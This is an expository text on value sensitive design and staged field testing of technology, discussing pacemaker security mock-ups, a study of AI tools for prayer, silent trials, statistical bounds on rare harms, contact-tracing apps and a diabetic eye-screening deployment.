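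Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, made rough physical mock-ups of eight possible solutions and showed them to patients. Three relied on a password, which the patient would carry on the back of a medical alert bracelet, as a barcode tattoo, or as a barcode tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. Three more were wristbands that block strangers from accessing the implant while the patient wears them, but let any hospital's equipment reach it once they are removed. One did only this, one also sounded an alarm near strong magnets and called 911 in a cardiac emergency, and one had an extra function of the patient's choice, such as a watch. The last two solutions required no action from the patient: an implant that detects an emergency and opens itself to all equipment, and a device that medical staff hold against the patient's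 body to obtain a temporary key.

The tattoos were stickers stamped with ink, and coloured tape distinguished the wristbands. Friedman and colleagues say they kept the mock-ups rough to suggest that the designs could still change. They also made two sets of slightly different-looking wristbands so that patients would not judge the idea by one prop, but some patients still reacted to the particular object.

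The researchers expected patients to dislike the tattoos but included them because people at security conferences kept suggesting tattoos as the answer to lost passwords.

Denning and colleagues interviewed 17 patients from a clinic in Boston. They dropped four interviews, two because they were incomplete and two because of an irregularity in the questions, which left 13 patients aged 41 to 80. Each patient discussed the good and bad points of every mock-up, then said which ones they liked, disliked, and would choose to use. The researchers could not classify two patients' answers to these last questions, so the ratings come from 11 people.

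| Mock-up | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password on a medical alert bracelet | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain wristband | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wristband with alarm and emergency call | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wristband with a function of the patient's choice | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Implant that opens itself in an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device held against the body by medical staff | 3 | 0 | 3 |

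The patients' reasons are more informative than the totals. One patient, who was Jewish, said that a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp, and said of the bracelet, "It would make me feel like an invalid". Several people objected to the implant that opens itself because it would do so without their knowing, which the designers could fix with a vibration or a sound. Others worried that a hospital might not have an ultraviolet lamp, or that staff might not know to look for an invisible tattoo. A usability test of the tattoo would have timed a nurse scanning a barcode, which might have revealed the lamp problem but not the association with the camps.

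Patients liked the wristband with the alarm and the emergency call much better than the other two. The researchers infer that patients valued its safety features, which seems likely, but the ratings can't show which of the two features they wanted. One patient thought a sudden alarm would be very distressing.

### Value dams and flows

To choose among the mock-ups, Denning and colleagues adapted a VSD technique called value dams and flows. Designers first remove the dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to. They then favour the flows, which are options that a good share of people find appealing. Miller and colleagues used the technique in 2007 to design a system for sharing code and knowledge inside a large software company, where employees' concerns about privacy, reputation and anonymity conflicted. They applied it to the company's policies as well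 as to the software. A simple majority vote could have given the company a feature that most employees liked but a few found intolerable.

According to Friedman and colleagues, researchers have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7 to 10% of stakeholders, but the right figure is an open question. Each of the 11 patients is 9% of the group, so one patient can remove an option at a 7% threshold, while it takes two at 10%. The choice makes no difference here, because seven of the eight mock-ups each had at least two patients against them. Strictly applied, the rule leaves only the device held by medical staff, which three people liked.

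The rule is also meant for strong objections, but the patients said only which systems they disliked. In the table, a patient who finds a wristband ugly counts the same as one who associates a tattoo with genocide.

Even with a better question, 11 people are too few to measure a share as small as 7%. If a proportion p of all patients object to an option, the chance that a random sample of n patients includes no objectors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 10% object, the chance that a sample of 11 includes none of them is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. The table below compares this with a sample of 100, assuming that designers remove any option that at least 7% of the sample object to.

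| | 11 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all patients object: chance of wrongly removing the option | 43% | 23% |
| 10% of all patients object: chance of wrongly keeping it | 31% | 12% |

Nobody disliked the device held by medical staff, but this doesn't prove that it is below the threshold. Even if 24% of all patients disliked it, there would be about a 5% chance that a sample of 11 included none of them. With so few people, the objections are more useful as a list of problems to investigate than as an estimate of how common those problems are.

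Denning and colleagues looked for a set of systems that would give as many patients as possible at least one they liked, rather than applying the rule strictly. They began with the device that nobody disliked and added the wristband with the alarm and emergency call. The implant that opens itself would have added less, because it tended to appeal to people who already liked the device (the correlation was 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, against −0.13 for the wristband). With these two systems, seven of the 11 patients had at least one they liked. The third choice, the ultraviolet tattoo, had poor ratings, but the two patients who liked it liked neither of the others, so it brought the total to nine.

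Three of the 11 patients disliked the tattoo and three disliked the wristband, so a strict rule would have removed both. The researchers' choice is still reasonable, because a dam makes the most sense for a feature that everyone has to accept. No patient would have to accept a tattoo if there were two alternatives.

However, offering a choice shifts some of the burden to other people. As Denning and colleagues acknowledge, emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had. Hospitals would need equipment and training for all three systems, and manufacturers would need regulatory approval for them. The patients' ratings can't measure any of this. A later study, *Beyond Usability* (Denning, Friedman and colleagues, 2014), examined the needs, constraints and values of medical stakeholders.

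### What a mock-up of an AI system leaves out

A mock-up of a bracelet can show most of what matters about how the bracelet will behave, but a mock-up of an AI system leaves out much more, because nobody knows exactly what a trained model will do until it exists. Suppose the tax office shows its officers a sketched screen with ten flagged declarations. The designer chose which taxpayers to flag, so the flags can be biased only in ways the designer thought of. The sketch therefore can't reveal the emergent bias that worries Umbrello and van de Poel, which nobody thought of in advance.

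A Wizard of Oz prototype has a related weakness, because the tax inspector who secretly plays the software will make different mistakes from the real system. The inspector may get tired or misread a figure, and will probably hold back a result that looks absurd. A neural network might wrongly flag every taxpayer who has two part-time jobs. Officers who had learned to trust the hidden inspector would be badly prepared for such errors. The exercise could still show whether they read an explanation before acting on a flag.

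Designers can now build a working prototype, often within an afternoon, by writing instructions for a general-purpose language model. Such a prototype makes real mistakes, which is an advantage over a storyboard, but the final product may make different ones. If the tax office asked a language model to pick out suspicious declarations, the model's errors would depend on the text it had learned from and on the wording of the request. The office's own network would learn from past inspections and could copy the inspectors' bias. A fairness test of the prototype would therefore reveal almost nothing about the network's fairness.

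The difference is smaller if the finished product will use the same language model. Even so, developers may add filters, connect the model to a database, or change the instructions, and any of these can alter its behaviour. They would need to repeat the tests on the version they intend to release.

Small studies also miss rare errors. A chatbot might give a harmful reply once in every 200. If 21 people try it and each receives five replies, there is a 59% chance that none of them will see a harmful one. If the released product gives 100,000 replies a day, about 500 of them will be harmful.

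One partial remedy is to put errors into the prototype on purpose. In the earlier example, 36% of the tax tool's flags in group A were wrong. The office could give its officers 25 flagged declarations from that group, nine of them from honest people, and see how many they dismiss, then repeat the test for group B and compare. This would show what officers do when the tool is wrong before anyone trains a network, though it wouldn't predict how often the real tool will be wrong.

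Design fictions, which are invented accounts of a future technology, can also include errors. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) uses them to build on VSD. A fiction can show a failure in detail, including its effect on someone who never used the system, but only if somebody has imagined that failure.

### Four AI systems for prayer

A recent study shows that people can say a lot about an AI system that hasn't been built. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) first asked eight Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks. From the diaries and interviews, they identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community, and authenticity, by which participants meant sincerity and a genuine connection with God.

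The researchers then designed four AI systems around these values. Daily Thankful would search a person's messages, photographs and posts for things to be grateful for. Prayer of the Past would print an old entry from the person's prayer journal at a seemingly random moment. Question for Your Prayer would ask probing questions about a prayer, and Prayer of the Other would show anonymous prayers by people with similar concerns. The researchers gave a one-page pamphlet with a storyboard for each system, rather than working versions, to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had also kept diaries, and interviewed them about it.

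Fourteen of the 21 were willing to use Daily Thankful, and 12 were willing to use Prayer of the Other. The figures for the other two systems were 13 and nine. Everyone discussed the systems in the same order, so small differences between the figures may not mean much.

The interviews revealed a conflict that the totals do not show. One participant felt uncomfortable with Daily Thankful because the software finds the moments to be grateful for, when the purpose of a prayer of gratitude is to look back over the day oneself. Participants also disagreed about having to type their prayers. Some found it tedious and wanted to speak instead, while others thought that writing would make them pray more carefully. A usability test would normally count the typing as a burden, but removing it would have made the system worse for the second group.

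Other participants feared that an old prayer could bring back a traumatic memory, or that the number of things to be thankful for would overwhelm them. One compared Question for Your Prayer to an interview with "a very analytical person". Another expected to be more honest with an AI than with people she knew.

These participants were reacting to an AI they imagined. The one who disliked the questions also predicted that the system would sound rigid even if it was meant to be empathetic, but the storyboard couldn't show whether it would. A participant in the diary study, by contrast, had tried a prayer assistant based on ChatGPT. He complained that it wrote everything for him and left no room for his own thoughts, and he preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. His complaint is about something the software did, so a designer can act on it with more confidence.

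Kwon and colleagues would not regard this as a failure of their method, because they intended the designs to provoke reflection and don't think a majority's preference invalidates a minority's experience. Their approach also let them conclude that leaving AI out of an activity can be a legitimate design choice, which would have been harder to conclude by comparing finished products.

The study reveals less about indirect stakeholders. Daily Thankful would read messages from friends and relatives who had not agreed to this, and Prayer of the Other might show strangers a prayer about a neighbour's illness. One participant did want moderation of prayers that mention or criticise particular people. But the 21 participants took part as possible users, and people in the neighbour's position might have raised more concerns.

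### Who takes part, and what their reactions are worth

An open invitation doesn't guarantee a varied group. For the diary study, Kwon and colleagues advertised in Korean and English to several religious communities at a university, yet all eight people who joined were Christians in their twenties. Researchers often don't report how they chose which groups to study. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) examined 17 projects in detail. Only three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders, and only seven reported participants' demographics.

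Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify leaving a group out as well as including one. If people can't take part themselves, advocates may speak for them. Friedman and colleagues also warn that differences in power can affect what people say. For example, a junior tax officer may not criticise a mock-up in front of the manager who commissioned it.

A more basic objection is that asking people what they want doesn't reveal what is morally important. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits's argument that VSD can't tell genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". The value dams and flows method is open to this criticism because it counts people's objections without weighing their reasons. Denning and colleagues' interviews are less open to it because the patients gave their reasons, and a reader can see that the memory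 of the camps is more than a matter of taste. The line isn't always clear, though, because disliking the look of a wristband seems trivial but can lead a patient to leave it in a drawer, and then the implant is open to anyone. Someone still has to decide which reasons carry moral weight, because a mock-up can't show that. Manders-Huits would have designers rely on an explicit ethical theory, while Van de Poel, as we saw, would have the people involved deliberate together.

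People also may not do what they say they will. Five of Denning's patients liked the wristband with the alarm, but only three would choose it, and nobody knows how many would still be charging it six months later. Answers can depend on the question. Ten of 12 patients were not worried that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, yet seven of nine agreed that future implants should have protection. Attitudes can also change once people have used a technology. One diary participant in the prayer study recalled that before the pandemic people had considered remote worship heresy.

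Objections to a mock-up are probably more reliable than enthusiasm for it. A patient who can't bear the idea of a tattoo because of what it represents already has all the relevant information. But a patient who likes a wristband after holding it for a few minutes hasn't yet slept in it, showered without it, or explained it to colleagues, and only a field test can show whether they still like it after that.

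### How seldom projects reach building and testing

All of this depends on a team building something and showing it to people, which few published VSD projects have done. Winkler and Spiekermann searched for work on VSD from 1996 to 2016 and could read 219 of the 229 publications they found. Of those 219, 106 applied none of VSD's three kinds of investigation (conceptual, empirical and technical). Another 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed to individual methods, and 11 proposed extensions of the approach. The remaining 17, about 8%, developed a technology using all three kinds of investigation.

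Only four of the 17 teams reported repeating any part of their work, which Winkler and Spiekermann call alarming. In seven projects, including Davis's household prototype and the parent–teen phone app, the teams did their technical work before their empirical work, so they could ask people about an actual design. The other ten teams did the technical work last. Six of those ten reported no iteration, and may never have taken the result back to the people it was for.

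The figure of 17 depends on what counts as developing a technology. It includes the phone app but not Denning and colleagues' study, though researchers used mock-ups in both. Even a more generous count would leave a large majority of the papers in the review without anything for stakeholders to try. The review covers only academic publications, so it doesn't show what companies do.

Cociancig and Heuer cite a later review by Gerdes and Frandsen as further evidence that VSD research neglects technical investigations. They could not confirm this neglect in the AI studies they reviewed, but their count of technical investigations included those that produced only a list of design requirements. Some studies did collect feedback on a system or prototype but left the redesign to future work.

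Sadek and colleagues report that technical teams often find it unclear how to use the results of a design workshop, and come to see such work as a burden on top of their normal duties. This may be part of the difficulty. Their framework tries to solve the problem by having workshops produce materials that a chatbot team needs anyway. Prompted language models may also help, since a team can use them to turn a workshop's ideas into an interactive prototype the same day. VSD researchers had hardly begun to study such models when Cociancig and Heuer last updated their search, in January 2025. Only one of the 37 studies in their review mentioned generative AI.

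## How should a field test grow from a few users to full release?

In a field test, people use a system in its intended setting or one close to it, so any harm is real. The usual safeguard is to start with a few users and add more in steps. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) call this "falsifiability and incremental deployment" in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, and it is one of the seven principles for socially beneficial AI that Umbrello and van de Poel adopt as norms.

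A requirement is falsifiable if a test could show that the system fails it, as with the tax tool's limit of 2 percentage points on the gap in wrongful flags. Floridi and colleagues want developers to make their most critical requirements, such as safety, falsifiable and to test them first in a protected setting. If the system passes, the developers test it in wider settings or test less critical requirements. They must be ready to halt or change the deployment as soon as an unwanted effect appears.

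Proofs and simulations can't replace the later steps, because their results hold only if their assumptions are true. Floridi and colleagues cite software for planning patrols that protect wildlife. Its developers had assumed fairly flat land, so it planned poor routes until field tests exposed the mistake.

Floridi and colleagues also argue that testing can show that a system is untrustworthy but not that it is trustworthy, since developers would have to try it in every possible context, which would amount to full deployment. They also speak of increasing levels of trustworthiness, and without such levels there would be no reason to prefer a system that had passed four trials to one that had passed none. The size of a trial without failures gives a rough measure of the level reached.

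### What each stage can measure

The table shows how the tax office might take its fraud-detection tool through four stages. The numbers and stopping conditions are invented.

| Stage | Who sees the flags | What the office can measure | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Researchers only | Wrongful flags in each group, on this year's declarations | The 95% interval for the gap isn't wholly below 2 points |
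| Supervised pilot | Ten officers, whose supervisor checks every decision to inspect | How officers respond to right and wrong flags | Officers follow more than half of the wrong flags planted as a check |
| Randomised comparison | Officers in offices chosen by chance | Fraud found and honest people inspected, compared with other offices | The gap in inspections is larger than in offices without the tool |
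| Staged release | 5% of offices, then 25%, then all | Rare harms, workload, changes in how people file | Flags arrive faster than officers can review them |

In silent running, or shadow mode, the system processes real cases as they come in, but nobody acts on its outputs. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test at a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model predicted from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. One team treated the infants without seeing the predictions, which another team recorded. The model did no better than chance on new patients, mainly because the image format had changed. The researchers could correct this before the model affected anyone's care.

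Silent running is a good time to test fairness, because the cases are current and a biased output can't yet hurt anyone. Kwong and colleagues compared results by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code, and surveyed families about the use of AI in their care. But the 75 studies in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* overwhelmingly reported technical measures of performance, with much less on stakeholders or how people would interact with the system. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials.

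Effects on users, such as overtrust, can't be studied until the pilot, when users first see the system's predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that researchers then study how often clinicians override the system, whether they rely on it too readily, and how it disrupts their work. A pilot may still make the system look better than it would in normal use, because officers who know that a supervisor will check each decision are likely to read declarations more carefully than usual.

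A pilot also has no comparison group. If officers inspect fewer honest people during the pilot than the year before, the tool may have helped, or people may have made fewer mistakes on their forms. Assigning the tool at random creates groups that are alike, on average, in everything except the tool. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that researchers publicly register which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them before collecting data, so that they can't search the results for a favourable effect.

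The tax office would do better to randomise whole offices than single declarations, because officers who have learned from the tool's flags may apply what they learned to declarations without flags. But results from the same office tend to be similar, so each extra declaration adds less information. With m declarations per office and a correlation ρ between results in the same office, the effective sample size is the total number of declarations divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 offices handle 1,000 declarations each and ρ is only 0.01, the 20,000 declarations provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. That is far too few to determine whether a gap as close to the limit as 2.5 points is within it. If the tax office intends to give every office the tool eventually, it can use a stepped-wedge design, in which offices receive the tool in random order and those still waiting serve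 as the comparison.

Developers often skip this stage. An analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration found registered prospective trials for only 2.5% of them (reported in HealthDay, 2026).

In staged release, developers give the system to a small share of users, monitor the results, and then widen access. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after developers have tested the monitoring and their ability to roll back to the previous version. Rollback protects future users but doesn't reverse earlier harm. The tax office can switch off its tool in a minute, but that doesn't undo a wrongful inspection someone has already been through.

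Whatever the stages, before the office sees any results it should write down the conditions for widening the test. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns software that assigns tasks to AI agents, recommends the same. It also recommends that developers break the results down by type of case, because a good average can hide harm to one group of users.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose 300 people use a system and it harms none of them. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed this situation for surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no complications. If none of n patients suffers a complication and n is above 30, they recommend using 3/n as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate. For the 300 users, the upper limit for the rate of harm is therefore about 1%.

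The rule comes from the same formula as the chance of missing an objector in a small sample. If each user's chance of harm is r, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n.

| Users in the trial, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmed users this still allows among a million |
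|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Reaching such numbers can take a long time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial that covered 1,052 admissions in six months at a London children's hospital. At that pace, 3,000 admissions would take about 17 months.

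The bound is also weaker for minorities. If 10% of the 3,000 users belong to group B, the trial includes only 300 of them, so its results are still consistent with a 1% rate of harm in that group. An office that reports only the overall figure would imply a limit on harm to group B ten times lower than the trial supports.

The rule assumes that the users are independent, that they resemble future users, and that someone would notice any harm. The first assumption fails if 3,000 declarations come from the clients of 30 accountants, each of whom fills in every form the same way. The trial might then provide little more information than 30 cases would, with an upper bound near 10%. The last assumption is doubtful for many values. For example, a taxpayer may never learn that a biased tool prompted an inspection.

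Requiring a trial with no serious harm can also reject a tool that meets the standard. Suppose the tax office will accept a rate of serious harm below 0.1%, and so requires 3,000 cases with no serious harm. A tool that harms one person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing. The office could instead allow up to two harmed people among 6,300, which gives the same upper bound on the rate of harm. The tool's chance of failing would drop to about 61%, but the trial would harm about three people on average, rather than one or two.

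### When the larger system is a different system

Even a large trial that finds no problems supports release only under similar conditions. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, argues that organisations should approve each use of AI for a specific scope and reassess which evidence applies whenever that scope changes. Scope includes the volume of use, the system's authority to act and the human checks around it.

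In Srivastava's worked example, 1% of a system's actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. The organisation will tolerate a loss of up to $300,000 a year. Its reviewers can check 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a pilot with 300 actions a day, they check every action, but even without review the loss would be $219,000 a year, which is within the limit.

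The organisation then plans to expand to 1,644 actions a day. Without review, the yearly loss would be about $1.2 million, so the reviewers would have to stop 75% of unsafe actions. At that volume, they could check just over a third of all actions and would stop about 31% of the unsafe ones. The model and the reviewers are as good as before, but above roughly 920 actions a day the reviewers stop too few unsafe actions. The pilot could not have shown this because it never reached the limit of what the reviewers could check.

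Srivastava also doesn't let evidence carry over from a system that recommends an action to one that takes it. If the tax office tested its tool with officers approving every inspection, that trial would not count as evidence for a version that opens inspections by itself, and the new version would have to return to an earlier stage.

### A pandemic app for donating data

Umbrello and van de Poel give Corona Datenspende as an example of an app released without staged trials. They write that the crisis "invited direct deployment rather than prototyping" but that this might prove unwise. They recommend a series of trials that starts with mock-ups and grows in size, much as researchers test a new drug. These trials should cover how people behave as well as how the app works technically. Designers can protect privacy partly through technical choices, such as storing data on the phone, but only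 a trial can show whether an app makes its users careless about keeping their distance from others.

Datenspende collected donated readings in which a raised pulse combined with less activity suggested fever. *Effectiveness of Digital Forced-Choice Nudges for Voluntary Data Donation by Health Self-trackers* describes the aim as an early warning system that might predict the spread of the virus before official case numbers arrived. Umbrello and van de Poel call Datenspende a contact tracing app, which is wrong because it didn't record who had been near whom. Germany released a separate tracing app, Corona-Warn-App, in June 2020. Some of the risks that Umbrello and van de Poel discuss, such as people switching off their phones to hide their contacts, apply to tracing apps, not to Datenspende.

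Scale affects the two kinds of app very differently. According to *Wearable data reveals distinct characteristics of individuals with persistent symptoms*, 535,556 people contributed data through Datenspende between April 2020 and the end of 2022. That is about 0.6% of Germany's population, but each person's readings were useful whether or not anyone nearby took part. A small trial could therefore show quite well what the app would do, although smartwatch owners are not typical of the population.

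### Why a small tracing trial misleads

A tracing app can register a contact only if both people use it. If a share p of the population uses the app and people meet at random, the app can register about p × p of all contacts.

| Share of people using the app | Share of contacts between two users |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 36% |

A tracing app used by 0.6% of the population, Datenspende's share, would cover about one contact in 24,000. Multiplying the result of a 10% trial by six to predict the result at 60% would be badly wrong, because coverage grows 36-fold.

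Some contacts go undetected even when both people use the app. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) measured this for Smittestopp, Norway's first tracing app, using 26 million contacts recorded over 18 days in 2020. One iPhone detected another 54% of the time. A central server counted a contact if either phone detected the other, so the chance of detecting a contact between two iPhones was 1 − 0.46², or 79%. Across an equal mix of iPhones and Android phones, it was about 80%. At 60% uptake, both people would have the app in about 36% of contacts, so the app would find about 30% of all contacts.

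Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) points out that research suggested tracing apps could help at uptake well below 60%, although the press came to treat that figure as the minimum for any effect. Elmokashfi and colleagues estimate that 40% uptake would be enough to control an epidemic in which each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others, provided that people isolated quickly. If each would infect 2.7 others, the app would need 95% uptake. Low uptake in a small trial therefore doesn't show that the app has failed, and the trial's organisers need a requirement that doesn't depend on uptake, such as detecting 80% of the contacts between users. They can then calculate what this implies for a whole country.

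They can also choose where to hold the trial. Ten thousand users scattered across a country of ten million would cover one contact in a million, but in a town of 20,000 they would cover a quarter of the contacts among residents. People also tend to meet others like themselves, which raises coverage in groups where the app is popular and lowers it elsewhere. If 60% of one group and 20% of another use the app, it covers 36% of contacts within the first group and 4% within the second. The first group then has three times the uptake but nine times the protection, which matters if the second group has older phones or less trust in the government.

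Some effects on values appear only when many people have the app. An employer has little reason to demand an app that one worker in ten uses, but may well demand one that most already have. A small trial can't show whether using the app will remain voluntary, and no formula can predict this, so the organisers have to look for pressure to use it at each later stage.

### A trial that changed the plan

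In May 2020 the British government began a trial of its own contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight, which has about 140,000 inhabitants. The BBC's *Coronavirus* reported that the National Health Service (NHS) had indicated it would go straight from the island to a national rollout, but ministers abandoned the design in June. According to The Independent, the app detected only 4% of contacts on iPhones and 75% on Android phones, while a model from Apple and Google detected 99% on both. The UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* says that field testing and the island trial had revealed problems with both designs, and that many countries were discovering such problems only after releasing an app to everyone.

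The failure also affected the balance between public health and privacy. The abandoned design would have given the health service more access to data, which some people saw as a benefit and others as a threat. Since the app missed nearly all contacts on iPhones, its users would have given up some privacy for very little protection.

The trial prevented a bad national release, but engineers could probably have found this fault for less money by putting a dozen iPhones in a room and counting how often they detected one another. The island was better suited to finding out what people would do after an alert. The government tried the replacement on the Isle of Wight, in the London borough of Newham and among NHS volunteers before releasing it in September 2020.

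### Who decides to stop

Norway released Smittestopp nationally in spring 2020 but tested its alerts in only three municipalities. In June, the country's data protection authority announced plans to temporarily ban the app from processing personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) gives the authority's reasons. Only about 14% of people aged 16 or over were using the app, and infections were so rare that the operator couldn't easily check whether the alerts reached the right people. Yet the app collected continuous location data from every user, and anyone who wanted to take part in tracing also had to agree to research.

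The Norwegian Institute of Public Health operated the app. In the institute's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), its director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the authority and said that losing time on the app would leave Norway less prepared for new outbreaks. The institute nevertheless stopped collecting data and said it would delete what it held. Norway launched a replacement in December.

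The authority objected that the institute was imposing a heavy burden on privacy without documenting a benefit. People accept that burden partly so that others can learn something, so this seems a good reason to stop a trial, even though the authority had not shown that the app harmed anyone. Because Norway's epidemic was small, the institute couldn't answer the trial's main question.

The later measurements make the case less one-sided. Elmokashfi and colleagues used anonymised totals from the app to show that it detected contacts well, and estimated that manual tracing would have missed at least 11% of the close contacts the app found. But if 14% of people used the app and were spread at random, it would have covered about 2% of contacts and detected about 1.6%. The institute could also have measured detection between phones in the three test municipalities without tracking people everywhere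 else.

The Norwegian case suggests that the operator shouldn't be the only one who can stop a trial. An operator has usually spent money on the system and made promises about it, and may sincerely believe that another month will resolve any doubts about it. In hospitals, ethics boards can control the move to a live trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes checks for bias across subgroups as a core requirement of these boards during silent running of surgical AI. For the tax office, it would be sensible to let any supervisor pause the tool at once, but require an independent panel, including taxpayers, to approve a restart or a wider trial.

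How much evidence is enough depends on the requirement. A single confirmed case of the tool sending tax records to an unauthorised company should stop the trial, because the limit is zero. For a rate, such as the gap in wrongful flags, the panel needs a large enough sample and must decide beforehand how often to check the results. If an office checks the figures every week and ends the trial as soon as they look good, it will eventually end it in a week when they look good by chance. Weekly checks for harm can instead stop a good system too soon, but that mistake is usually easier to correct.

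### Testing on people who have not agreed

Medical researchers normally ask participants for informed consent, but a field test often affects people who were never asked. Taxpayers don't choose which tool checks their tax returns. A contact-tracing app can affect people who never installed it, because a user who gets no alert may feel safe and stand closer to them.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that informed consent is a poor fit for such trials. Developers may be unable to identify everyone affected. Even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block the trial, however much it would benefit others. The information people need to give informed consent may also not exist yet, because the trial is partly meant to produce it.

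Van de Poel replaces individual consent with 16 conditions, derived from ethical codes for experiments on human subjects.

| Moral principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Those in charge monitor the risks and protect privacy while doing so. They are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. They contain risks as far as is reasonable. They scale up deliberately. They keep the set-up flexible, so that society isn't locked into the technology. They avoid undermining resilience. |
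| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Responsibilities are clear, including responsibility for stopping. |
| Respecting autonomy | The subjects have information about the experiment. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. The subjects can influence it. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people don't take part, or they receive extra protection or particular benefits. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Those in charge reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it. |

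Van de Poel intends the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and thinks stronger moral reasons can override any of them. Datenspende did well on withdrawal, since donors could stop at any time. Smittestopp did badly on monitoring, because the app was collecting data from all its users before the institute had a working way to anonymise it for analysis.

Van de Poel argues that releasing a new technology is already a "de facto" experiment, since some of its effects will be unexpected however carefully its designers prepare. Skipping the field test to avoid experimenting on the public therefore makes everyone take part at once. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because of a dilemma that van de Poel takes from David Collingridge. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't know its effects, but by the time they know them, it may be too entrenched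 to change.

The word "experiment" is somewhat loose here. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to papers on this debate, reports the philosopher Peter Kroes's argument that scientific control loses its standard meaning when applied to a technology in society. An ordinary release has no comparison group, and often nobody records the results. These gaps strengthen the case for a deliberate trial, because an uncontrolled release exposes more people and yields less information.

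Van de Poel's reply doesn't justify every trial, though. Developers can also leave a technology unreleased, and sometimes they should. A trial may place the risk on people who would gain little from the final product, such as residents of a poor district chosen because they are unlikely to complain. Even silent running can raise an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that it is difficult to obtain consent when a hospital system may detect a dangerous infection in a patient whose doctors can't see the warning. The researchers could agree beforehand on when they would alert the doctors, although alerting them would affect the results.

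Withdrawal is the hardest condition for the tax tool to meet, because people can't opt out of paying tax. The office could partly make up for this by asking parliament to approve the trial, publishing how the tool works, and letting anyone the tool flags ask for an officer to review their declaration without seeing the flag. It could also compensate honest people for time lost to inspections, which would give the office a financial reason to keep wrongful flags rare.

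## What have field tests found that laboratory tests missed?

A field test can harm people, so it should reveal something that a laboratory test would miss. Engineers usually begin with laboratory tests, in which they try an AI system on stored data or prepared questions. These tests show how good the system's answers are, but reveal much less about whether the answers arrive in time, whether anyone acts on them, and how they affect other people.

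### Images the software refused to read

Google's system for screening the eyes of people with diabetes is a well-known early example. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait weeks for a specialist's opinion, whereas the software could assess a photograph in minutes. The relevant value was timely care for people with little access to a specialist.

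*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reported a laboratory test of software against human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. This is a fair way to test how well software reads an image, but it leaves out every patient whose photograph is too poor to read.

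For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system in use at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken, so many photographs were unclear. The rejected images would have produced no result however accurately the system read the others.

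The software refused to judge unclear images, which is a sensible safety rule, and it would have passed a laboratory test of whether it followed that rule. In the clinics, the rule meant referring patients to a specialist elsewhere, and they could lose a day's work by going. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected an image that they thought showed a healthy eye. They may sometimes have been wrong, since Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess such images.

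The software also needed an internet connection. When one clinic's connection failed for two hours, staff screened 100 patients instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected it to make the patients travel unnecessarily.

The researchers removed part of this burden without changing the model. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, an eye specialist began reviewing the rejected images together with the patient's records, so a rejected image no longer led automatically to a referral.

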